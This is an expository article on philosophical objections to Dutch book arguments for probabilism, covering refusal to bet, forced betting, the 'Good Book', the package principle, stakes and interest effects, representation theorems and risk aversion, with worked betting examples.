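# Objections to Dutch book arguments: refusing to bet, risk aversion and the package principle

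## What does a Dutch book argument assume?

A Dutch book argument uses bets to try to establish probabilism, the claim that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability. Someone may be fairly sure that it will rain tomorrow, for example, and surer still that two and two make four. Philosophers call these degrees of belief credences and normally write them as numbers between 0 and 1. According to the argument, if a person's credences break the axioms, there is a set of bets, each acceptable to her at her own prices, that together lose her money whatever happens. Such a set is called a Dutch book, and the argument assumes that a rational person would not be open to one.

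The British philosopher Frank Ramsey raised the idea in passing in "Truth and Probability" (1926), and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made it a foundation for the theory of probability in 1937. The name is bookmakers' slang, according to Sherman Lehman's *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955). Nobody knows where the slang came from. Alan Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments* (2008), mentions a story about Dutch merchants of the 17th century, but thinks it speculative. At a racetrack the bookmaker posts the odds and the public picks among them, but in the philosophers' version the person with the beliefs posts the prices and the "bookie" is the clever customer.

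Brad Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, remarked that if the number and variety of refutations measure an argument's importance, the Dutch book argument matters a good deal. Most of the objections are practical: the person can refuse to bet, for instance, or she may value money in a way that distorts the prices she gives for bets. These objections don't dispute the argument's arithmetic, which is short.

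### Prices and axioms

A bet on a proposition pays a fixed amount, the stake, if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Someone whose credence in heads is 0.5 expects a bet on heads with a $1 stake to pay 50 cents on average. In general, someone with credence p expects a bet with stake S to pay pS on average. This is her betting price, the price at which she is indifferent between buying the bet and selling it. Selling means taking the price now and owing the stake if the proposition turns out true. At this price, the buyer gains S − pS if the proposition is true and loses pS if it is false, and the seller's gains and losses are the reverse.

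The axioms are the standard ones, in their simplest form, for a finite stock of propositions:

1. Non-negativity: no credence is below 0.
2. Normalization: the credence in any tautology is 1. A tautology is a sentence that is true by its logical form alone, such as "it will rain or it will not".
3. Finite additivity: if X and Y cannot both be true, the credence in "X or Y" is the credence in X plus the credence in Y.

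Credences that violate any of these are incoherent.

### A book on two horses

Horses A and B are in a race with other runners. They cannot both win, but they may both lose. A person has credence 0.4 that A will win, 0.4 that B will win, and 0.7 that one of them will win. Additivity requires the last credence to be 0.8, so her credences are incoherent, though they would hardly seem crazy to anyone.

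A bookie sells her a $1 bet on A for 40 cents and a $1 bet on B for 40 cents. He then buys a $1 bet on "A or B" from her for 70 cents. All three prices are her own. Her gains and losses, in cents, are as follows.

| Result of the race | Bet on A, bought at 40 | Bet on B, bought at 40 | Bet on "A or B", sold at 70 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | +60 | −40 | −30 | −10 |
| B wins | −40 | +60 | −30 | −10 |
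| Neither wins | −40 | −40 | +70 | −10 |

She has paid out 80 cents and taken in 70, so she is down 10 cents before the race starts, and the result can't change that. If either horse wins, she collects a dollar on one bet and owes a dollar on another.

Each bet looks fair to her on its own, and the sure loss appears only when the bets are added together. On the first bet, she has a 0.4 chance of gaining 60 cents and a 0.6 chance of losing 40, so her expected gain and expected loss are both 24 cents. On the bet she sells, a 0.3 chance of keeping 70 cents balances a 0.7 chance of losing 30.

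To generalize the example, let her prices for $1 bets be p on A, q on B and r on "A or B". If r is less than p + q, the bookie sells her the two separate bets and buys the combined one, and she loses p + q − r. If r is greater than p + q, he does the opposite and she loses r − (p + q). The loss is proportional to the stakes, so with $1,000 bets the person in the example loses $100.

In *Coherence* (1987), Brian Skyrms gives a case of the second kind, in which the bookmaker is the victim. Three contracts each pay a pound of gold, one if Stewball wins, one if Molly wins, and one if either wins. The bookmaker values the first two at one ounce each and the third at four. A customer buys the first two for two ounces, sells the bookmaker the third for four, and then repeats the trades, gaining two ounces each time before the race is run.

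A single bet is enough to exploit a violation of either of the other two axioms. Someone who violates non-negativity by pricing a $1 bet at minus 20 cents will pay another person 20 cents to take it. She loses 20 cents if the proposition is false and $1.20 if it is true. Someone who violates normalization by pricing a $1 bet on "it will rain or it will not" at 90 cents will sell it for 90 cents and have to pay out $1, since the bet must win. If her price is $1.10, she will buy the bet for $1.10 and get $1 back. The argument needs several bets at once only for additivity, so only that case depends on the assumption, which critics dispute, that several bets together are worth the sum of their separate prices.

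### The theorem and its converse

These recipes cover every way of breaking the axioms, so they prove the Dutch book theorem: if a set of betting prices violates the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book.

By itself this is no reason to obey the axioms, because everybody might be open to a Dutch book, coherent or not. Hájek compares this to death. Anyone who violates a given rule will eventually die, but so will everyone who keeps it, so the prospect of death is no argument for the rule. The converse theorem rules out this possibility for Dutch books: if a set of betting prices obeys the axioms, there is no Dutch book consisting of bets at those prices. John Kemeny, in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), and Lehman proved it independently in the same year. Kemeny called the axioms "necessary and sufficient" for fair betting prices. Hájek complains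 that presentations of the argument often leave out the converse, and he wants it among the premises.

The horses show why the converse holds. Let the person raise her credence in "A or B" to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for "neither". The bookie may now choose any stakes he likes: a dollars on A, b dollars on B and c dollars on "A or B", with a negative number wherever he wants her to sell. Her net result is

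- 0.6a − 0.4b + 0.2c if A wins,
- −0.4a + 0.6b + 0.2c if B wins,
- −0.4a − 0.4b − 0.8c if neither wins.

If we multiply the first two lines by 0.4 and the third by 0.2, her credences in the three results, and add them, the sum is zero whatever a, b and c are. Three losses cannot average to zero, so if she loses in one case she must gain in another. The general proof, which Wolfgang Schwarz sketches in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, works the same way. No bet that a coherent person accepts at her own prices has a negative expected payoff. The expected payoff of several bets is the sum of their expected payoffs, so it isn't negative either, and the collection cannot be a guaranteed loss.

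The converse requires some care about what counts as a sure loss. Susan Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, considers the sentence "nothing is both red and green all over", which is necessarily true but not a tautology. The second axiom as it stands therefore lets a person give it a credence below 1. If she then bets against it, she is bound to lose, even though her credences satisfy the axioms. One can avoid this by strengthening the axiom to cover all necessary truths, or by narrowing the meaning of "sure loss". Kemeny and Lehman also limited the bookie to a finite number of bets. These are minor repairs, and they don't affect the horse example.

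### From the theorem to the argument

Nobody in this debate disputes the mathematics, which Skyrms calls "rather trivial". But the theorem is about prices and sums of money, and probabilism is about what it is rational to believe. Getting from one to the other takes further premises. Hájek sets them out, as a first pass, roughly like this:

1. A person's credences match her betting prices.
2. If her betting prices violate the probability axioms, there is a Dutch book consisting of bets at those prices.
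3. If there is such a Dutch book, she is susceptible to losses, come what may, at the hands of a bookie.
4. If she is susceptible to such losses, she is irrational.

It follows that anyone with incoherent credences is irrational.

The bookie needs no inside information. Armendt describes him as someone who knows the bettor's prices but knows nothing about the world that she does not. A bookie who had fixed the race could take money from anybody, coherent or not, so we could infer nothing about the bettor's credences from her loss. Hájek goes further and argues that the bookie's knowledge and motives are irrelevant. Inside information lets a bookie win in the circumstances he knows to be actual, whereas a Dutch book guarantees him a profit in all circumstances, and even an incompetent bookie could put together a Dutch book by accident.

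The second premise is the theorem. Each of the others has its critics.

Objections about money and risk target the first premise. A person who needs one more dollar for the bus home may sensibly gamble at odds she would otherwise refuse, so her price is a poor guide to her credence. Buying a bet can also affect whether the proposition is true. Schwarz is quite confident on a given day that he will buy no bets, but he would be foolish to pay anything close to £1 for a £1 bet on that proposition, since buying the bet would make the proposition false.

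Vineberg credits a subtler objection to Brian Hedden (2013). The calculation that made 40 cents a fair price for the bet on A used 0.6 as the person's credence that A would lose. That assumes her credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, which is part of what the argument is meant to establish. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. If she weighs the gain and loss on a $1 bet by these two credences, they balance at a price of 50 cents for either bet. She can then buy both bets for a dollar and collect a dollar whatever the weather, so she loses nothing even though her credences are incoherent. To show that she faces a sure loss, the argument has to assume that a credence of 0.6 makes her price 60 cents, and a critic can ask why it should.

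There are two objections to the third premise. The better known is that the person can decline the bets, or may never meet a bookie. The other is to the package principle, Hájek's name for the assumption that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values. Someone who rejects this principle can find each of the three horse bets acceptable and still refuse to take all three together.

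How strongly the first complaint counts against the third premise depends on what "susceptible" means, as does much of the dispute about refusing to bet. If it means only that the losing bets exist and would cost her money if she made them, then her freedom to refuse is no objection to the third premise. But the fourth premise is then harder to defend, because it is much less obvious that a merely possible loss makes anyone irrational. If "susceptible" means that she is in real danger of losing money, the fourth premise looks more plausible, but the third looks less plausible because she can refuse the bets.

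Critics also object to the fourth premise on the grounds that incoherent prices allow a sure gain as easily as a sure loss. Hájek adds that some sure losses don't result from bad reasoning. Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. Before astronomers discovered this, a careful person would have been less than certain that the two were the same, and might have bet against it at suitable odds. She was bound to lose, since a thing cannot fail to be itself, but her reasoning was not at fault. A sure loss is also not always the worst option, since losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

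Defenders can answer part of this by saying that the argument sets a standard for an ideal reasoner, who sees every logical consequence of what she believes. An ordinary person may reasonably doubt a hard theorem of logic, but an ideal reasoner would not. Even she could not learn by logic alone that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, so defenders also have to restrict the premise to losses that the person could in principle detect by reasoning alone, such as the loss of 10 cents on the horses.

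### Practical and epistemic irrationality

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion may be weaker than the one probabilists want. Losing money is a practical misfortune, but probabilism concerns epistemic rationality, which is about whether a person's beliefs are reasonable apart from their practical consequences. Hájek therefore lists a second, stronger conclusion, that a person with incoherent credences is *epistemically* irrational. This does not follow from the first conclusion without more argument.

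He illustrates the gap with an example from David Christensen's "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991), in which the Bayesian Thought Police torture anyone whose credences violate the probability axioms. It would be foolish to be incoherent there, and in that sense irrational. But the torture would be no evidence that incoherent credences are defective as beliefs, just as torturing coherent people would be no evidence against coherence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point with a reward: an offer of a million pounds for believing that the moon is made of cheese would make the belief useful but no better supported.

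The bookie threatens a fine and the Thought Police threaten torture, so a defender of the argument has to explain why the bookie's threat reveals anything more than theirs. The natural reply is that the police impose their penalty from outside, while the bookie uses only the person's own prices. Ramsey had something like this in mind when he tied the loss to choices that depend on how the options are described. Pettigrew (2020), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, likewise starts from the role of credences in guiding decisions and argues that if incoherent credences always guide action badly in some way, that counts against them.

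Christensen (1996) doubts that the practical trouble is real, since no clever bookies know people's credences and can force them to bet. He adds that real trouble would not obviously show that the beliefs were at fault. He agrees that incoherent credences are defective, but does not think the defect lies in a person's preferences. Someone who is more confident that A will win than that A or B will win seems to have made a mistake about the race, and she would have made it even if she had never cared about money.

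## Why not simply refuse the bets?

Anyone who looks at the three bets on horses A and B can work out that she will end up 10 cents down, so the obvious response is to refuse them. Henry Kyburg, an American philosopher and long-standing critic of the subjective theory of probability, made this objection in "Subjective Probability: Criticisms, Reflections and Problems" (1978). He argued that a rational person will turn down any set of bets that she is bound to lose, whatever her credences are. She can discover the loss by deductive logic alone, by adding up her gains and losses for each possible result and finding that every total is negative. The totals are the same whether she is certain that A will win or thinks A has no chance. If Kyburg is right, incoherent people can protect themselves from a Dutch book as well as coherent people can.

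Refusing is less simple if the bets come one at a time. Suppose she has bought the bets on A and on B for 80 cents in all, and only then sees that selling the bet on "A or B" would guarantee a loss, so she declines. She has escaped the sure loss, since she will be 20 cents up if either horse wins. But her two bets together pay a dollar if either horse wins, and her credence that one of them will is 0.7, so by her own credence she has paid 80 cents for something worth 70. To avoid this, she would have had to refuse one of the first two bets, each of which looked fair on its own. This doesn't refute Kyburg, because she can always refuse every bet, but it does suggest that something was wrong with her prices before she was offered the third bet.

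A defender might try to rule out refusal by assuming that a person always takes a bet whose expected value to her isn't negative. Vineberg replies that this assumption is false. A more careful version says that she *ought* to take such bets. In *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, Pettigrew (2018) calls the principle that is supposed to fix the prices a rational person must pay "Ramsey's Thesis". The objection in his title is that she should maximize expected utility, roughly the average worth to her of the possible outcomes, and that this often leads to different prices. This objection also seems to favour Kyburg, because if she has to choose between all three horse bets and none, she is comparing a certain loss of 10 cents with no loss.

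She may also never meet the bookie. Hájek compares the threat to the possibility of a painful death in Venice. You face that possibility only if you go to Venice, but that is hardly a reason to stay away, since the decision should depend on how likely such a death is and how much you would enjoy the trip. Likewise, the possibility of a Dutch book should not affect what a person does unless she thinks it likely enough that a bookie exists, wants to harm her and will take whichever side of each bet he needs. Most people rightly think there is no such bookie in their neighbourhood. It would be odd for probabilism to require them to think otherwise, since it is supposed to leave people free to form their own opinions about such matters of fact.

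### Forced betting

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter responded in "A Modified Dutch Book Argument" (1976) by imagining a person who can't refuse to bet. She has to post a price for every bet and trade at those prices, while her opponent chooses the stakes and decides whether she buys or sells. She cares only about money, and each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. They held that incoherence is irrational in this situation, then extended the verdict to people who are free to refuse. For this they used a principle of universalizability, roughly that a set of credences can't be irrational for one person and fine for another just because the first has to bet.

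Kennedy and Chihara (1979) object in *The Dutch book argument* that even a person who has to bet may have good reason to think that nobody will exploit her incoherent prices. As Vineberg reports their argument, the opponent might need to know a very complicated logical truth to make the book. The opponent might also take the other side of each bet and give her a sure gain. That would be strange in a forced betting game, but if she expected it, she would do well to post incoherent prices.

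The prices she posts may also differ from her credences. Suppose she is sure that A will win, and knows that her opponent will sell her the bet at whatever price she names. She should name a price of zero and collect a free dollar. Rowbottom (2007), in *The insufficiency of the Dutch Book argument*, similarly argues that a rational person might assign a betting "probability" of zero to an event she is sure will occur. Skyrms, who defends the Dutch book argument, agrees that the best odds to post depend on who is likely to turn up and how they tend to bet, and that these odds may be far from one's real degrees of belief.

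Vineberg considers a stricter, competitive version of the example, in which a person has to bet against an opponent who makes no mistakes and is out to make as much money as he can. The person should then post coherent prices, because otherwise the opponent will bankrupt her. But this is only advice about what prices to post when forced to bet against such an opponent. Someone who isn't forced to bet can ignore it, and even someone who is can post coherent prices while her credences remain incoherent. Jackson and Pargetter needed to move from this case to a conclusion about everyone's beliefs, and the forced bets do little to support that step.

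### What the bookie knows

A bookie with inside information can take money even from a bettor whose credences are coherent. Suppose the bettor has credence 0.4 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.8 in "A or B", and the bookie knows that B will win. He sells her a $1 bet on A for 40 cents and buys a $1 bet on B from her for 40 cents. When B wins, she loses 40 cents on the first bet and 60 cents on the second, a dollar in all. If A had won, she would have made a dollar, and if neither had won, she would have broken even. The two bets are not a Dutch book because, as Hájek notes, inside information ensures a win only in the actual case.

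The assumption that the bookie knows no more than the bettor still has a use. It keeps the person's prices tied to her credences, because an offer from someone who may know more than she does is itself evidence. Suppose she has posted a price of 40 cents for the bet on A and a stranger steps up, wanting to sell it to her. She thinks it equally likely that he knows the result and that he doesn't. If he knows, he will sell only if A is going to lose, and otherwise he will buy. If he doesn't know, he is as likely to buy as to sell. The probability that he wants to sell is then 0.25 if A will win and 0.75 if A will lose. By the usual rule for learning from evidence, her credence in A should fall from 0.4 to

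(0.4 × 0.25) / (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75) = 0.1 / 0.55,

or about 0.18. If he had wanted to buy, it should have risen to about 0.67. So she should pay him no more than 18 cents for the bet and should accept no less than 67 cents for it, although her credence was 0.4 before he approached. She no longer has a single price at which she is indifferent between buying and selling, and she can reasonably refuse to trade at 40 cents in either direction. Hájek mentions the general problem, which is that credence and price can come apart whenever a person sees a connection between the proposition and some feature of the bet, including the fact that someone has placed it.

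A bookie who knows more logic than the bettor poses a harder problem, because the loss really is guaranteed. *In Defence of the Dutch Book Argument* (Davidson and Pargetter 1985) discusses an example from Kennedy and Chihara. A person is forced to bet and must set prices for bets on a sentence and on its negation. She knows that one of the two is a logical truth, but not which. Suppose her credence in each is 0.5, so she prices each $1 bet at 50 cents. A bookie who has found the proof buys the bet on the logical truth from her for 50 cents, and she has to pay him a dollar. The only prices that could protect her are $1 for one sentence and nothing for the other, and she would have to guess which sentence to price at $1. If any other prices meant certain ruin, it would be prudent to gamble on a guess, but it would be strange to say that she ought to *believe* the guess when her evidence favours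 neither sentence.

Davidson and Pargetter reply that the trouble arises only because the bookie knows something that she doesn't when he chooses which side of the bet to take. Without that knowledge he can't make sure that she loses, so they add a condition to the forced betting situation to exclude it. This deals with the example, but it also weakens the argument. Her credence of 0.5 in a logical truth violates the normalization axiom, at least if the axiom covers all logical truths, and a bookie who is no better at logic than she is can't reliably exploit this. With the added condition, the forced betting argument therefore gives her no reason to obey the axiom in the cases where obeying it is difficult. One can say that the axioms apply only to an ideal reasoner, who would have found the proof already, but then the argument has less bearing on ordinary people than it seemed to.

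This problem affects additivity less. To make the book on the horses, the bookie needs to know only the person's three prices and that A and B can't both win, which she knows too. He would need to be better at logic than she is only if two propositions were incompatible for a reason she had missed.

### The Good Book

So far the bookie has wanted to take the person's money. In "Scotching Dutch Books?" (2005), Hájek asked what happens if he wants to give her some. She is equally willing to buy or sell each of the three horse bets, so a generous bookie can reverse the trades. She sells him the bet on A for 40 cents and the bet on B for 40 cents, and buys the bet on "A or B" for 70. The payoffs cancel whatever happens in the race, so she is certain to gain 10 cents, having taken in 80 and paid out 70.

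Hájek calls such a set of bets a Good Book. The same reversal works for any Dutch book made of bets at a person's own prices, so anyone open to a sure loss is also open to a sure gain. Incoherent people can therefore make a guaranteed profit from bets they consider fair, and coherent people can't. A parallel to the Dutch book argument would then be that, since it is irrational to pass up a guaranteed profit, a rational person should violate the probability axioms. Nobody accepts this conclusion. But if the possibility of a sure loss counts against incoherence, it is hard to see why the possibility of a sure gain shouldn't count equally in its favour.

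One natural defence is that bad bookies are more common than good ones, but this makes the argument depend on a fact about bookies. The claim may well be true, since people who offer bets to strangers are generally not trying to lose money. But probabilism was supposed to hold everywhere, and incoherence would become the rational policy in a town where most bookies were good. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the freedom to refuse. Suppose that 99 bookies out of 100 are bad and each offers a set of bets that loses 10 cents, while the good one offers a set that gains 10 cents. A person who does the arithmetic refuses the 99 losing sets, accepts the other and ends up 10 cents ahead. Bad bookies would be a serious threat only if she could not recognize a losing set or could not turn it down.

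The original argument considers only bets that the person regards as *fair*, meaning bets at exactly her own price. But someone who would pay 40 cents for a bet would be even happier to pay 35. Hájek's own repair is therefore to replace "fair" with "fair or favourable", where a favourable bet is one on better terms than her own price. There are four theorems to check, two about sure losses and two about sure gains.

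| Theorem | With "fair" bets | With "fair or favourable" bets |
|---|---|---|
| If her prices violate the axioms, some set of these bets guarantees a loss | True | True |
| If her prices obey the axioms, no set of these bets guarantees a loss | True | True |
| If her prices violate the axioms, some set of these bets guarantees a gain | True | True |
| If her prices obey the axioms, no set of these bets guarantees a gain | True | False |

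The first and third theorems still hold because every fair bet also counts as fair or favourable, so the same sets of bets prove them. The second still holds because better terms can only raise a coherent person's expected payoff. The fourth fails because a favourable bet can guarantee a coherent person a profit. Suppose she pays 80 cents for a $1 bet on "it will rain or it will not". The bet is worth $1 to her, so the price is favourable, and she makes 20 cents whatever the weather.

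Without the fourth theorem, the case for incoherence has the same flaw as an argument from the fact that rule-breakers eventually die. Incoherent people are open to sure gains, but so is everyone else. In the horse example, suppose the person becomes coherent by raising her credence in "A or B" from 0.7 to 0.8, and the generous bookie repeats his offer. She still considers it fair to sell the bets on A and B for 40 cents each, and she now considers it a bargain to buy the bet on "A or B" for 70 cents, so she takes all three and still makes 10 cents. If the other bookie returns and asks her to *sell* the bet on "A or B" for 70 cents, she will refuse because the price is now too low, and so avoid the sure loss.

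The repair restores the difference between gains and losses by describing more accurately which bets people are willing to take. It doesn't answer Kyburg's objection, however, because the agent can still turn down the bets in the first theorem. Vineberg adds that an incoherent person may happen to end up on the winning side, so the possibility of a sure loss isn't enough to condemn incoherence.

### The bookie as a dramatic device

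Some defenders of the argument think that questions about bookies miss the point. Before Ramsey mentioned the "cunning better", he complained that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability would choose differently according to how the same options were presented, and he thought this absurd. Skyrms treats the bookie as a dramatic device and the Dutch book as a symptom of a deeper fault. He separates the study of that fault from the question of how to post odds profitably, which he expects to be extremely complicated. He imagines a bookmaker whose only customer will run every Dutch book in reverse, so that the bookmaker always gains. That bookmaker would do well to post incoherent odds. Skyrms thinks that such cases, like the worry that cunning bettors are rare, concern only the dramatic device.

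Armendt describes a Dutch book as selling a person something at a high price and buying it back at a low one. Separate bets on horses A and B together pay a dollar if either horse wins and nothing otherwise, and so does a single bet on "A or B". Yet the person prices the pair at 80 cents and the single bet at 70 cents. Armendt calls this divided-mind inconsistency: giving two different evaluations to the same option at the same time. Refusing to trade protects her money, but she still has two prices for the same thing. The rarity of real bookies doesn't help her either, because the inconsistency exists even if nobody exploits it.

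Armendt doesn't try to derive the flaw in a divided mind from the losses it might cause, and he thinks it would be hard to find a more basic principle to derive it from. He allows that the flaw may be minor and that a large enough reward could outweigh it. He also places it in the person's judgments, so it need not make her crazy or blameworthy.

This is a better answer to Kyburg than forced betting, because it doesn't require the person to place any bets. But it does require the two things she evaluates to be the same, and critics have questioned this even apart from the dispute over whether the pair is worth 80 cents to her. Hájek points out that two logically equivalent sentences are still two sentences. Someone who fails to notice that they are equivalent may have overlooked something rather than contradicted herself. The charge of contradiction is also harder to apply to normalization.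 Armendt says that anyone who prices a $1 bet on a tautology at something other than a dollar is valuing it differently from a gift of a dollar, even though both yield a dollar. That seems right for "it will rain or it will not". But Vineberg considers someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because she hasn't heard that it has been proved. She has a single opinion about the theorem, and it is not obvious that she has made two conflicting judgments.

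If the bookie only serves to dramatize an inconsistency, he doesn't have to win. Hájek remarks in "Scotching Dutch Books?" that sure gains would dramatize it equally well. When the person trades with the generous bookie, she sells the pair of bets for 80 cents and buys back the same prospect for 70. Her 10-cent profit shows that she has two prices for the same prospect as clearly as the loss did.

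## Do betting prices measure belief when stakes and risk matter?

Someone with coherent credences can still have betting prices that aren't additive, because what a bet is worth to her depends on how much money it involves. In "Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments" (1997), Patrick Maher uses himself as an example. His credence that a coin will land heads is 1/2. He is indifferent to paying $5 for a bet that pays $10 on heads, but he would rather not pay $5,000 for one that pays $10,000. His credence is the same in both cases, so his attitude to the larger bet must reflect something else.

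Maher then supposes that he becomes indifferent to the larger bet when its quotient, the price divided by the stake, falls to 1/3. A $10,000 bet on heads costs $3,333.33 at that quotient, and he is also indifferent to the same bet on tails. Together the two bets cost $6,666.67 and pay $10,000 however the coin lands, a sure gain of $3,333.33. His credences in heads and tails are 1/2 each, and there is nothing wrong with them. But his quotients add up to 2/3, so he would be incoherent if they were his credences.

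A person doesn't need strange tastes to behave like this. Suppose a woman has $6,666.67 in savings, and doubling them would be exactly as good for her as halving them would be bad. This fits a logarithmic utility function, which Buchak (2017) gives in *Replies to Commentators* as a standard example of diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If she buys the bet on heads for $3,333.33, she will end up with either twice her savings or half of them, so with credence 1/2 she is indifferent. If she sells the bet, she needs to receive $6,666.67 for it to face the same two prospects. A bookie who wanted to reverse the trades and take $3,333.33 from her would have to buy both bets at 1/3, and she wouldn't sell at that price. Her credence lies between her buying price and her selling price.

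### Small stakes

The traditional remedy is to keep the stakes small. This works quite well for this woman, who would pay about $4.998 for a $10 bet on heads, only a fifth of a cent less than the $5 her credence suggests. An error that small could hardly explain why the other person priced the two horses 10 cents apart on a dollar.

Maher replies that no currency has a constant marginal utility, so smaller stakes reduce the error but don't remove it. Even a small error matters because probabilism is an exact claim. Someone whose credences in heads and tails add up to 0.9999 violates it, as does someone whose credences add up to 0.7, and we can't use roughly accurate prices to distinguish the first person from a coherent one. Some people also value small sums unevenly, like the traveller who is a dollar short of her bus fare. Ramsey also noted that people may not bother about trifles. A person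 who gives no thought to a one-cent bet will name a price that reveals little about her beliefs, and raising the stakes to get her attention brings back the original problem.

### Waiting for the result

Betting prices can also differ from credences because bets take time to settle. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1988), in *Against Conditionalization*, consider a "perfectly cold-blooded" bettor who cares only about the money and neither enjoys nor fears gambling. If she buys one bet on a proposition X and another on not-X, each paying $1 if it wins, she is certain to collect a dollar. But she can't use the money she has put up until the bets settle, and she will want some return on it. So she will pay less than a dollar for the two bets together, even though her credences in X and not-X add up to 1.

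Suppose a bettor could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the bets settle in a year, and both sides have to deposit their money with a third party. If her credence in X is 1/2, she will pay at most 47.6 cents for a bet that pays $1 if X is true, because 47.6 cents would grow to 50 cents in a year. If she sells the bet, she has to deposit the difference between the price and the dollar she may owe. She will deposit no more than 47.6 cents, so she won't sell for less than 52.4. Bacchus and colleagues conclude that, on the usual link between odds and belief, her degrees of belief in X and not-X would have to add up to less than 1. But she offers less than 50 cents only because she wants interest on her money, so it seems better to give up the link.

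A defender can correct for interest or imagine bets that settle at once. Bets that may never settle are harder to handle. Weatherson (1999), in *Begging the Question and Bayesians*, says he would rather bet on the Yankees to win the next World Series than on Oswald having killed Kennedy. He is more confident about Oswald, but the baseball bet gives him some chance of being paid. Maher had tried to deal with such cases by asking biologists whether they would bet for or against the theory of evolution if extraterrestrials had watched the earth since its formation and would settle the bet. They all bet on evolution. Weatherson replies that this only shows how people bet when the proposition *can* be verified. That is a fair point about actual prices, but a defender who already assumes an imaginary bookie can perhaps also assume an imaginary judge who settles every bet.

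### Paying in utility

If the problem is that dollars vary in value, the obvious solution is to pay bettors in utility instead. Weatherson mentions that the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1954 using lottery tickets as the currency. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and a single prize, each ticket adds a thousandth to the holder's chance of winning, so the hundredth ticket is worth as much as the first to someone who maximizes expected utility. Weatherson therefore finds it odd that Maher treated the lack of a suitable currency as a fatal flaw.

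Maher also objects to how defenders obtain the utilities. They usually use a representation theorem, which proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility with some probability function and some utility function. The theorem supplies both functions together, so a defender who uses it to find a person's utilities has already found her credences, which obey the probability axioms. This makes the Dutch book redundant, and Maher recommends relying on the theorem instead.

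This may be too quick, because one can measure utilities before most credences. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, describes Ramsey's method. Ramsey first looks for an event where the person is indifferent between getting a prize if it happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't, and he assigns her a credence of 1/2 in that event. He then compares differences in utility using only gambles on such events, and measures her other credences afterwards. But his method assumes that she maximizes expected utility, so it won't satisfy a critic who doubts that assumption.

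Maher's own alternative also has critics. Weatherson argues that it begs the question against anyone who rejects additivity, such as followers of the theory of evidence developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. On their theory, a person with little evidence either way may have a low credence both in a proposition and in its negation. Weatherson's example is an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are yellow and the other 60 are red or black in an unknown proportion. There are four gambles:

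| Gamble | Red | Black | Yellow | Value on the Dempster–Shafer credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | £1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on yellow | 0 | 0 | £1 | £1/3 |
| Bet on red or black | £1 | £1 | 0 | £2/3 |
| Bet on yellow or black | 0 | £1 | £1 | £1/3 |

Many people prefer yellow to red in the first pair and "red or black" to "yellow or black" in the second, since they know the chances of the gambles they choose. The Dempster–Shafer credences support both preferences. They are 0 in red, 0 in black and 2/3 in "red or black", which violates additivity. The preferences also violate independence, one of the axioms that Maher needs. The two pairs differ only in what a black ball pays, and within each pair it pays the same on both gambles, so according to independence that payoff should not affect the choice.

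Maher defends the axiom by splitting the choice into stages. The person learns what she will get if the ball is black, and says in advance whether she would bet on red or yellow if it isn't. Weatherson agrees that it would be irrational to answer differently just because a black ball now pays £1, but he denies that the staged choice is the same as the original one. The original choice depends on her credence in "red or black", while the staged one depends on her separate credences in red and in black. Replacing the first credence with the other two is safe only if it equals their sum, which is additivity. Maher's argument might still persuade someone with no settled view about additivity, but it can't persuade someone who rejects additivity.

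### Simple agents

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, has a different worry about representation theorems. They show that we can describe a person as having certain credences, but not that she really has them. Credences also help explain things other than preferences, such as a man's fear that there is a stranger in his house or an athlete's poor performance when he expects to fail. A description that fits someone's preferences perfectly may therefore fit the rest of his psychology badly. For this reason, Christensen treats the link between credences and prices as normative, in that a person's credences justify her in regarding certain bets as fair.

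Christensen limits the effects of money and risk on his argument by applying the norm linking credences to fair bets only to a *simple agent*, who values nothing but money and values every dollar equally. If a simple agent has credence 2/3 in a proposition, he should regard as fair a bet that wins him $1 if it is true and loses him $2 if it is false. Because he values every dollar equally, the outcome of one bet doesn't change how much the gains or losses from another matter to him. Christensen concludes that a simple agent's credences are defective if they justify a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

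Maher objected that an earlier version of the argument needs a further premise, that the sum of two fair bets is fair, and that this premise already assumes additivity. Christensen answers that his argument rests on a more general intuition that beliefs should fit together, which would appeal to people who have never considered whether probabilities add.

Christensen admits that there have never been any simple agents. He thinks the conclusion extends to the rest of us because the simple agent's bets only reveal a defect in his beliefs. The bets of someone with the same beliefs but more complicated tastes may not reveal the defect, but there is no reason to think her tastes have removed it. This is more convincing than the parallel step from people who have to bet to people who don't, because it doesn't depend on anyone being in danger. It does depend on the claim that a simple agent should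 price bets by multiplying credence and stake. Neth describes Bob, who values every dollar equally and believes a coin is fair, but will pay no more than 10 cents for a $1 bet on heads. Bob seems to meet the definition of a simple agent, unless his dislike of risk counts as something else he values.

### Risk aversion that utility doesn't capture

The standard explanation of Bob's caution, that he doesn't value every dollar equally, can't account for the choices of some cautious people. In a problem due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If they maximize expected utility, the first preference implies that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is greater than 0.10 times the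 utility of $5 million plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing. The second implies the reverse. So no assignment of utilities fits both preferences, however steeply the value of extra money declines. Buchak cites a small study by Oliver (2003), who replaced the money with health outcomes and found the same pattern in 14 of 38 people.

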